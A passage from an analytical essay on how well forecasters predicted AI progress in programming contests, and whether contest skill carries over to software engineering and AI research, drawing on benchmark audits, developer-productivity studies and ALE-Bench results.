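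The panel answered the question about Hard problems between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best model to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. Later problem sets may be harder, but the institute says the question will resolve to at least 33%. The forecast for 2026 was therefore at least 19 percentage points too low, and AI reached the level expected for the end of 2030 more than four years early.

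The panelists disagreed a good deal. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. The two groups generally gave similar answers, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

Some of the error could be luck. According to a reader's comment under the institute's post, the quarterly set had only 15 Hard problems. The four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' 14% amounted to about two problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about 5% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for one model's score on one set, but the question apparently uses the best score by any model on any set, and the highest of many scores is more likely to be a lucky one.

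The Elo formula offers a better explanation. It gives a model's chance of solving a problem if the problem's difficulty is treated as an opponent's rating. At launch, o4-mini-high had a rating of 2116 on the benchmark, which gives it a 0.3% chance of solving a problem of difficulty 3100. A model rated 2500 would have a 3% chance, one rated 2900 a 24% chance, and one rated 3100 a 50% chance. So a model can gain almost 400 points while its score on Hard problems hardly changes, and then gain about 20 percentage points on those problems from the next 400. The Hard scores were zero at launch, and a few months later the four best models had each solved only one problem, but the ratings were already rising. Codesota, a site that collects benchmark results, lists later overall ratings on *LiveCodeBench Pro* of 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

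### Scoring a probability

The panel forecast a quantity, so its error is a simple difference. For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure is the Brier score. If p is the probability that a forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A certain forecast scores 0 if it is correct and 1 if it is wrong, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Researchers average the score over many questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that the best language model, GPT-4.5, averaged 0.101 on questions about real events, and that superforecasters did modestly better.

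The square is there to reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p. The score they should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Nothing they announce changes the last term, so they do best by making p equal to q.

On RyanBeck's question, Metaculus users gave a 0.8% chance that an AI would win a Codeforces contest in 2024. The question resolved No, so their Brier score was 0.008², or 0.000064, which is almost perfect. But the question was easy, and a forecast of 5% would also have earned an excellent score of 0.0025.

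In April 2025, traders in *Top score on codeforces by an AI model* put a 72% chance on an AI reaching a rating of 4000 or more by the end of that year. If no AI did, as the contest results suggest, this forecast has a Brier score of 0.72², or about 0.518, and the two forecasts average 0.259, slightly worse than answering 50% to both. If the market accepted a favourable simulation and resolved to "4000+", the forecast's score is 0.28², or about 0.078.

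Two questions are far too few to rank anybody, though.

### The forecasts and their outcomes

For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a forecasting tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022, before reasoning models. AI reached gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad in July 2025. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts had given this outcome an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Christiano suggested 8%, also in 2022, which was typical of experts.

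In June 2025, *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) compared models with past medal cutoffs and predicted gold-medal performance at the IOI and the ICPC finals "in the near future". But OpenAI had already reported a gold-level IOI score for o3 four months earlier.

"None" in the last column means the forecast was on the correct side of 50%. The table leaves out market prices from after the event, and forecasts of scores or percentiles without a clear result.

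| When | Forecaster | People | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Christiano | 1 | 8% for mathematics olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | Yes, July 2025 | Too slow |
| 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute tournament | 169 | 8.6% (experts) and 2.3% (superforecasters) for the same result | Yes, July 2025 | Too slow |
| For 2022 | Metaculus, APPS introductory score | 6 | 11.9% | 7.08% | Too fast |
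| For 2023 | Metaculus, APPS introductory score | 7 | 42.5% | 54.5% | Too slow |
| For 2023 | Metaculus, AI wins a programming competition | 186 | 1% | No | None |
| For 2024 | Metaculus, AI wins a Codeforces contest | 489 | 0.8% | No | None |
| September 2024 | Manifold, IOI gold before 2025 | 7 | 29% | No, by 33 days | None |
| September 2024 | Manifold, AI outcompetes the best humans in 2024 | 28 | 7% | Did not happen | None |
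| December 2024 | Metaculus, date of IOI gold | 40 | 25 February 2026 | 3 February or 11 August 2025 | Too slow by 387 or 198 days |
| At resolution | Metaculus, date of IOI gold | 42 | 28 November 2025 | 3 February or 11 August 2025 | Too slow by 298 or 109 days |
| January 2025 | Manifold, IOI gold before 2026 | 10 | 84% | Yes | None |
| Early 2025 | Altman | 1 | First place by the end of 2025 | July 2026 | Too fast by about 7 months |
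| Early 2025 | Weil | 1 | AI passes humans on "the competitive coding benchmark" in 2025 | Depends on the benchmark | Unclear |
| February 2025 | Metaculus, 80% of competition-level problems at first try | 138 | 18 March 2027 | Still open in late 2025 | Unknown |
| April 2025 | Manifold, best AI rating in 2025 | 28 | 72% for 4000 or more | Probably not reached | Probably too fast |
| April 2025 | Manifold, rating above 3985 in 2025 | 25 by July | 68%, then 25% in July | Probably not reached | Probably too fast, then none |
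| June 2025 | *Humanity's Last Code Exam* | 1 team | IOI and ICPC gold "in the near future" | IOI gold already reported | Too slow |
| July 2025 | Manifold, AI wins the AtCoder heuristic final | Not known | 25% | Second place | None |
| Various | Contestants on Codeforces | 4 | August 2025, January 2026, before 2030, about 2045 | July 2026 | Both directions |
| December 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute expert panel | 339 | 14% on Hard problems in 2026 | At least 33% | Too slow |

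### Wrong about AI, or wrong about the question?

Part of the error in the Metaculus forecast of IOI gold comes from the rules for counting a result. If the first gold were dated to August 2025 instead of February, the December forecast's error would shrink by about half and the final forecast's error by nearly two thirds. The rest of the error arose because forecasters underestimated what AI could do.

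The Manifold market on gold before 2025 missed resolving Yes by only 33 days, so its low probability isn't good evidence that traders judged AI correctly. The 2022 forecasts of gold in mathematics are much less open to this doubt, because people who gave it a 2.3% or 8.6% chance did not think AI would be that good by 2025.

Traders in the two rating markets could bet on a laboratory's simulated rating without expecting an AI to beat the best people in live rounds. A price of 72% is therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence about AI than Altman's prediction of first place, which a simulated rating could not fulfill.

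The APPS forecasts are also hard to judge because the benchmark's tests are weak. A forecaster could correctly predict how good the models would be and still get the score wrong.

### Which explanations fit?

AlphaCode's results made progress look slow and expensive, which probably explains much of the doubt before September 2024. The mistake was in the choice of trend, not in extrapolation itself. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that continued the current trend across all 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament, many of which were on climate and weapons. In programming, continuing AlphaCode's gains from extra samples would have predicted far too little progress, while continuing the 1,051-point jump from o1 to o3 would have predicted too much. AlphaCode's results also can't explain the expert panel's error, which came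 three years after AlphaCode and a year after o3.

Few forecasters foresaw how much reinforcement learning would improve AI performance on problems whose solutions a computer can check. This oversight fits the 2022 forecasts for mathematics well, because the same kind of training works where answers are easy to verify. It also fits the view of a Manifold trader who thought in 2023 that programming lacked the unlimited training data of a game like Go. But by 21 December 2024, OpenAI had released one reasoning model and announced a better one, and the Metaculus median was still more than a year later than the date the question resolved. Those forecasters either knew about the method and underestimated how soon it would lead to a gold medal, or hadn't revised their answers.

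Some evidence suggests that forecasters neglected the question. Metaculus's question about when AI would solve 80% of competition-level problems had 141 forecasters some time after 11 October 2025, only three more than in February. In those months OpenAI's systems reached gold-medal level at the IOI and solved every problem at the ICPC finals. Yet the median predicted date slipped by about ten weeks, to 26 May 2027. Part of that shift is automatic, because each month that passes without the event rules out some early dates, but a more active group of forecasters would presumably still have moved the median earlier.

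Low participation explains stale and jumpy numbers like these. The price for a rating above 3985 fell by more than a third in January 2025, when the market had at most six traders, and had recovered by April. But low participation doesn't explain why large groups, such as the expert panel with its hundreds of members and the 2022 tournament with 169, erred in the same direction. In that tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, as you'd expect if individual errors partly cancel, but taking a median doesn't remove an error that most forecasters share.

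One such mistake may be the belief that the last few rating points are the hardest to gain. The contestant who guessed 2045 gave this reason, and it would also lead an expert to expect only one more Hard problem in a year. *LiveOIBench*, a benchmark of recent informatics olympiads, provided evidence for this belief. It tested 34 models and found that the best, GPT-5, beat most contestants but not the top medallists. The models struggled most when a problem needed a clever new plan.

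The last stretch did take longer. OpenAI announced o3 about three months after releasing o1-preview, but getting from o3 to first place in the AtCoder algorithm final took another 19 months. Altman, who seems to have assumed that the top would be no harder to reach than the middle, was wrong by about seven months. The contestant assumed that it would be vastly harder and was wrong by nearly two decades. People who expected the last stretch to be harder were right, but they overestimated how much harder it would be.

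Altman and Weil also knew things that outsiders didn't. Altman, for instance, could cite an internal model that he ranked well above o3. But both worked for a company that gains when investors and customers expect fast progress. Murphy and colleagues found a similar gap on broader questions. Leaders of the big AI laboratories predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while the average expert on the panel gave a 23% chance to the scenario closest to those claims, rapid progress by 2030.

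Private knowledge could explain why Altman came much closer than the most sceptical contestants, and commercial interest could explain why he erred on the early side. But the Manifold traders, who had no product to sell, were about as optimistic in April 2025. They may have been following OpenAI's statements, or extrapolating from the same few ratings in the same way. Two predictions from one company are too few to separate what its executives knew from what they wanted others to believe.

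### Did forecasters correct their errors?

Prices in the rating markets rose too high in early 2025 and fell back by July. The traders who had bought at 68% were probably not the people who had doubted AI a few years earlier, so these errors don't show that one group went from being too cautious to being too confident.

A survey of forecasts for 2025 suggests that people who followed AI closely were reasonably well calibrated on benchmarks once they had seen o3. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses answers from 421 people, half of whom expected AI to be better and cheaper than human workers at every task by 2030.

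| Benchmark | Best score after o3 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The respondents' forecasts were too high on one benchmark, too low on two and almost exactly right on the fourth. On SWE-bench Verified, some reasoned that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve, but scores leveled off sooner than they expected. Scores on the Hard problems did later follow that pattern. On Cybench, the written reasons suggest that some respondents focused on how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend, and that others thought laboratories would be reluctant to publish high scores.

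The expert panel had less excuse for its low forecast, because in September 2025, two months before the question about Hard problems, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had published a paper showing that experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI on several benchmarks. The panel has since become somewhat more bullish. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, both groups raised their ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040, superforecasters by about twice as much, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

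Their short-term forecasts still look cautious. In the same survey, they predicted the length of the longest software tasks that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The best result at the start was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours. That covered more than four fifths of the expected rise, with over seven months left in the year.

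The table holds much less evidence that forecasters underestimate AI than its length suggests. The forecasts of IOI gold all depend on the same few test runs, and both 2022 forecasts about mathematics depend on one summer's result. The clear errors about capability concern only four events: gold in mathematics, gold in informatics, first place among the best programmers, and the score on Hard problems. Forecasters mostly underestimated the speed of progress on three of these and overestimated it on one. If each error were equally likely to go in either direction, at least three of the four would go in the same direction 62.5% of the time.

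Even those four aren't separate tests, because reasoning models were behind all of them, and in 2025 OpenAI used the same model to reach gold in both olympiads. One unexpected advance could explain most of the forecasts that were too slow, even if forecasters don't generally underestimate AI.

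## Does contest skill carry over to software engineering?

Few people need an AI that can win at AtCoder, so contest forecasts matter more if contest results indicate how good AI is becoming at software engineering, the work of building and maintaining programs that people use. Even after OpenAI's system beat 12 of the world's best contestants in July 2026, Understanding AI wrote that human programmers weren't obsolete yet.

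The argument for using contests as a proxy for software engineering is that both require correct code and careful reasoning, and models that improve at one seem to improve at the other. If so, a forecaster can follow contests instead of measuring engineering directly.

People who call contests a good proxy for engineering can mean different things. Some mean that models with better contest results are usually better at engineering too, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Others mean that progress in contests gives advance warning of progress in engineering, but the evidence for this is thin. A few mean that an AI that can win a contest can do an engineer's job, which looks false for the systems of late 2026.

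### What a contest leaves out

In the shop problem from the first section, a program has to find the largest total over consecutive days. A real shop owner would probably ask an engineer for "our best stretch", and the engineer would have to find out whether that means sales or profit, and whether a refund counts on the day of the sale or the day of the return. The figures might be in an old accounting program with some days missing, and other parts of that program might depend on how it stores them. A colleague would have to review the change, and someone else would have to modify it two years later because the shop had started selling abroad.

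A contest tests only whether an engineer can find a fast method and code it correctly. A fast method hardly matters for a search through ten years of daily figures, because they cover about 3,650 days and a slow program could check every run of days in under a hundredth of a second.

The premise about correct code is true but weaker than it sounds, because a contest's problem statement defines what "correct" means, while an engineer often has to work that out with other people.

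The premise about reasoning is stronger. During training, o3 learned to check a fast program against a slow, simple one, which engineers also do. But a lot of engineering depends on facts that reasoning can't supply, such as what the owner wants. Contest problems are fully specified, so solving them gives a model no practice at asking for those facts.

### Contest winners at Google

Employers make a similar inference about people when they hire successful contestants. The best-known evidence against it is a remark that spread online in 2015, made by Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google. *Berksons paradox* (2015) quotes him as calling a contest win "a negative factor for performing well on the job". He suggested that winners are used to solving a problem quickly and moving on.

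But Google's data covered only people Google had hired, and that selection can create a negative correlation by itself. In the example in *Berksons paradox*, students have a contest score and a job score, each from 0 to 100, and a university accepts anyone whose scores add up to at least 150. Suppose the two scores are unrelated and evenly spread. A student with a contest score of 100 needs a job score of at least 50, so accepted students with that contest score have an average job score of 75. A student with a contest score of 60 needs a job score of at least 90, so the average for those accepted is 95. The correlation among accepted students is −0.5, even though it is zero among all applicants.

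Google's interviews apparently showed the same effect. *Interviewing* (2010) quotes Norvig as saying that getting the worst possible score from one interviewer was one of the best signs of later success. Presumably Google hired such people only when something else about them was very impressive. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) points out that the correlation can't be negative in the general population, because most people can't code at all.

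Bartholomew Furrow, who once led engineering for Google's contest, gives more reasons to doubt the study in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017). The study dated from the mid-2000s and gave the same label to the winner of a major contest and to someone who had lost a minor regional round. Its algorithm scored each person on all their features together, and because those features overlapped, the score for any single one meant little. Furrow also thinks Google relied too much on contests when hiring. It hired him as an intern after one phone interview, when he had a physics degree, no experience and a good contest result.

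Norvig's remark is therefore poor evidence that contest skill makes people worse engineers. Stronger evidence about people would still be only a rough guide to AI, because a contestant who takes a job has spent years talking to other people, while a model may have trained on far more contest problems than conversations with confused customers.

### Do the scores rise together?

OpenAI tested the link between contest skill and software engineering in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, using two engineering benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. HackerRank's Astra dataset, which is unrelated to the model GPT-6 Astra, has 65 small projects that involve several files and common web frameworks. It gives the model no sample tests.

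| Step | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified | HackerRank Astra, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | +450 | +8.1 points | +9.98 points |
| o1-preview to o1 | +415 | +8.6 points | +3.03 points |
| o1 to o3 | +1,051 | +22.8 points | Not reported |

At each step from one model to the next, SWE-bench Verified scores rose by about two percentage points for every 100 points of Codeforces rating. This relationship is surprisingly steady, but it rests on three comparisons among one company's models. HackerRank Astra scores don't follow the same pattern. The first two steps raised the Codeforces rating by similar amounts, but the second raised the Astra score by less than a third as much as the first.

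OpenAI concludes that better reasoning helps with real engineering as well as contests. This seems right, but it doesn't show that practicing contest problems improved the engineering results. OpenAI used much more reinforcement learning for o3 than for o1, and it hasn't published what tasks that training included. If o3 also trained on engineering tasks, its contest and engineering scores would both rise even if skill at one didn't carry over to the other.

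Comparing o1-ioi with o1 at fixing bugs would have been a cleaner test. OpenAI had given o1-ioi extra training aimed specifically at hard programming problems, so any gain over o1 would have been good evidence of transfer, but the paper reports no engineering score for o1-ioi.

Comparing many companies' models at about the same time also helps. All 44 models in the IOI table that Vals AI published on 12 October 2026 appeared a month later in its *Vibe Code Bench*, which tests whether models can build web applications. Each model has up to five hours to build an application, such as a site where people post short messages to followers, from a description of less than a page. An automated agent then clicks through the application, running 20 to 60 tests.

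The table below shows some of the 44, with ranks that count only those models.

| Model | IOI score | IOI rank | Web application score | Web application rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | Joint 1st | 91.91% | 2nd |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | Joint 1st | 89.59% | 6th |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.17% | 5th | 80.50% | 23rd |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87.61% | 7th | 74.59% | 32nd |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.06% | 9th | 92.39% | 1st |
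| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 47.28% | 29th | 90.44% | 3rd |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 39.33% | 36th | 85.22% | 13th |
| Mercury 2.5 | 2.44% | 44th | 3.68% | 44th |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well the two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models,

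$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The squared rank differences across the 44 models add up to 6,425.5, which gives a rank correlation of about 0.55. Eight of the top ten models on the olympiad problems are also in the top ten for web applications.

Most of this agreement comes from the two ends of the table. The three weakest models at the olympiad are also the three weakest at web applications, and without them the correlation falls to 0.44. Among the 31 models ranked 11th to 41st at the olympiad, it is only 0.07, although their olympiad scores range from about 22% to 80%. Cutting off both ends of a list usually weakens a correlation, but this range is wide for one to nearly disappear. Someone choosing between two of these models would learn almost nothing about their web application skill from their olympiad scores.

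The effective sample is also smaller than 44 models, because eight of them come from OpenAI and six from Anthropic, and models from one company tend to share data and training methods. If all 44 were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.3 to 0.7. Six of OpenAI's eight models rank lower for web applications than for the olympiad, but none of Anthropic's six do. A company's training priorities may matter more here than general ability. A single comparison like this can support a claim that very strong contest models tend to be good at building applications, but it can't establish why.

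### Are the engineering scores sound?

Testing whether contest skill carries over to software engineering requires a good measure of software engineering skill. SWE-bench Verified was the standard measure until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. Even when its tests work, the benchmark covers a narrow range of tasks. According to Epoch AI, a human engineer could fix most of the problems in under an hour.

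OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests that reject correct solutions.

In one task, the model has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another task, the description covers one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also check for two other bugs that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

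About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. A model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, and the best reported score at the time was 80.9%. This casts some doubt on the survey in the previous section, where the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%. Those forecasters looked too optimistic about AI, but no model could have reached 88% without passing some nearly impossible tests.

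Models did pass some of these tests, apparently because of contamination. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't make explicit, and the model's chain of thought mentioned which version of the software had introduced it. When OpenAI gave it a short hint about another task, GPT-5.2 reproduced the human programmer's fix. Models from Anthropic and Google also reproduced details that they could only have seen in training.

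OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, as a replacement, but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review with human checks identified 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and human engineers put the share at 34.1%, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken.

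If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have the opposite fault to `get_annotation`. Their tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

These faults arise partly because SWE-bench tasks come from projects where programmers settled the details by talking to one another, and the test-maker takes only the final code and one message from that discussion. Contest organisers, by contrast, write a problem statement and tests to match. OpenAI has a commercial interest because it sells models that these benchmarks rank, but its published examples are specific enough for others to check, and it had itself recommended both benchmarks.

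The audits don't overturn the gains from GPT-4o to o3. Faulty tests limit scores near the top of the range, and the earlier models scored far below that. Contamination is harder to rule out, because OpenAI checked newer models for it but not the four in this comparison.

### Did contests give early warning?

In February 2025, OpenAI reported a gold-level olympiad score for o3. The same month, METR began a trial to measure how much AI helped experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in mature projects they had known for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

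The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), so o3's result did not mean that AI could already speed up this kind of work. However, the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro and Claude models, not the contest system, and o3's olympiad score came from many attempts at each problem.

METR (2026) reports a repeat of the experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers were 18% faster with AI (interval: 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new ones were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

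METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably put off others. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours.

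For example, suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the developer leaves the last task out of the trial, the trial will show no benefit.

A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, fits this explanation. It estimates a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted that AI would save a lot of time, which are the tasks they were most likely to withhold.

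METR believes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. On this reading, contest results were ahead of useful help by roughly a year. Some evidence doesn't fit that sequence. SWE-bench scores rose at the same time as contest ratings, and an older autocomplete tool had already helped programmers when language models were still poor at contests. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three experiments with 4,867 developers and found that those with the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

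Some of the delay may also have been people learning to use the tools. The best evidence for this comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the program.

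Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing with use. The main estimate for April 2026 is a 46% gain.

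The models improved over the same months, and He and colleagues couldn't separate that improvement from the effect of practice. In their analysis, an invented model release in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases. Developers also weren't randomly assigned to use AI. Two stricter methods put the average gain at only about 14% and 18%, and the second estimate was not statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

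So a forecaster who took o3's gold as a sign that AI would help engineers would have been right. But there is no reliable figure for how long after the gold that help arrived, and the forecaster couldn't have predicted from contest scores how long a company would need to adapt.

### More code, but less than proportionally more software

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both got full marks on the olympiad problems, but Claude Sonnet 5.5, which came ninth, did better than both on a test of software engineering. The test, run by Surge AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, gives coding agents 60 tasks that involve unfamiliar systems, choices of architecture and hidden risks. Sonnet scored 50.6%, Astra 31.1% and Argon 16.1%. Argon ran at a lower effort setting than the others, which may explain part of its low score.

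Maintaining code is also hard for AI models. Snorkel AI hosts a benchmark of how well code holds up over repeated changes, with 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. GPT-6 Astra passed 69.39% of the checkpoints on the basic measure but only 16.33% on the strictest one. Neither company gives scores for human engineers on these tests, so we can't conclude from the low scores that people would do better. But the results do show that a model with a perfect olympiad score can still fail many other programming tasks.

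Studies of real projects better show where the gains stop. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

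| Measure of output | Increase with all generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

The newest tools, which work on their own until they finish a task, don't add to the figure for releases. The researchers estimated no effect for them because they can't release software directly, according to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

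Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Their data fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor substitute for people's work at the next stage. If C is the amount of code, H is human effort and both start at 1, one version with equal weights (chosen here for simplicity) is

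$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output Y by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and adding still more code cannot raise it further. This limit applies even to a model that writes every program perfectly. Only more human effort, or AI that also does the later work, removes it.

User adoption may be a further bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues studied four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown in some of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study measures quality only indirectly and leaves out software that companies build for internal use.

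He and colleagues saw the same kind of bottleneck inside one company. Developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. New projects are the engineering work most like a contest, because the programmer starts with an empty file, but the newer projects also used more modern technology, which may explain some of the difference.

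Human review may not remain the bottleneck. At this company, the share of pull requests that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise. That is a crude measure of quality, because a change can stay in place and still make the program harder to maintain, and the study ended too early to show how the new code would hold up over time.

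## Does contest skill carry over to AI research?

Some forecasters expect AI progress to speed up sharply once AI systems can do the research that improves them, and contest results could help show how close that point is. The argument is that AI research involves a lot of hard programming and that the same reasoning models are used for contests and research. Whether this argument holds depends on which part of research a forecaster has in mind.

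### Which parts of research resemble a contest?

Suppose a hospital uses a model trained on last year's records to predict which patients will need to come back. This year the hospital admits many more elderly patients, so the predictions may get worse without anyone noticing. A researcher who wants a general way to detect such changes first has to decide whether the problem deserves months of work and which experiments would be conclusive. They then have to write the code and run the experiments on rented chips, perhaps for weeks. Finally, they have to judge whether the method works or only looked good on the data they happened to choose.

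| Part of research | Closest contest | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Neither | Contest organisers choose the problem |
| Designing experiments | Heuristic, in part | Contestants choose what to try, but the scoring rule already defines "better" |
| Writing code | Algorithm | Research code rarely has a complete specification |
| Speeding up code | Heuristic | Few differences |
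| Running long experiments | Heuristic, in part | A contest program runs for seconds, a training run for days or weeks |
| Judging results | Neither | An automatic judge gives the verdict |

Heuristic contests are the closest match to AI research overall, because nobody knows the best answer. Contestants try a method, measure it, work out what went wrong and revise it, sometimes for two weeks.

### ALE-Bench

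*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) turned 40 of AtCoder's past heuristic contests into a benchmark. In one problem, a delivery service has 1,000 orders, and the program must pick 50 and plan a short route that visits each pickup point before the matching customer. There are about 10^200 possibilities, so no program can check them all. An AI system can test its program, see the scores and revise it before the final evaluation. The benchmark then converts the program's rank among the original contestants into a "performance" number on an Elo-like scale that runs from 0 to about 3500.

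| System | Four-hour contests | Long contests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, without revising for a better score | 1116 | 946 | 1044 |
| o4-mini-high, revising for four hours | 1677 | 1307 | 1520 |
| ALE-Agent, on a ten-problem subset | 2285 | 1474 | 1879 |
| Average human contestant | 1252 | 1257 | 1260 |

An early version of ALE-Agent, the Sakana AI system that later won Contest 058, used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its average score would put it in the top 6.8% of human contestants. The basic agent scored 1167. Advice on standard techniques raised that to 1264, and a wider search, which produced about a thousand programs per problem, raised it to 1879. Most of the gain therefore came with the wider search, which also increased the cost from about $11 to $100 per problem.

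Both o4-mini-high and ALE-Agent did much worse on the long contests. Imajuku and colleagues think people use the extra days to find more sophisticated methods. But the comparison puts the AI systems at a disadvantage, because they had four hours even on problems that people had worked on for two weeks.

The systems were also uneven. AtCoder's rating formula, which rewards high scores without penalising low ones, placed o4-mini-high in the top 11.8% of people, but its average performance was only in the top 22.3%. It reached a performance of 1600 on 32.5% of the problems, while people with similar ratings did so on 56.2%. This unevenness matters more in research than in a series of contests, because one bad step can ruin a whole project.

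Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that ALE-Agent came 154th and then 21st in two live contests in 2025. The company found that the agent was very good at simulated annealing but struggled to design a method by watching how a program behaved and working out why, which is the skill closest to experimental research.

The agent's win in December 2025 doesn't show that it had learned this skill. Hiroomi Nochide, the problem's author, had thought that a high score would require experimental insight, but he said in comments published by Sakana AI that none appeared in the agent's logs. So an agent may be able to score well without doing anything like research, even on a heuristic problem that seems to require it.

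Later results on the benchmark are harder to interpret. *KAPSO* (2026) reports 1909.4 for a newer agent on the ten-problem subset, but its 30-point lead over ALE-Agent could easily be noise. On a 2024 problem about drawing a polygon, ALE-Agent's best program would have come fifth. An agent in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) beat the human winner's score on the same problem. Researchers often test agents on this problem, so contamination and repeated tuning may both have helped.

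### Making training code faster

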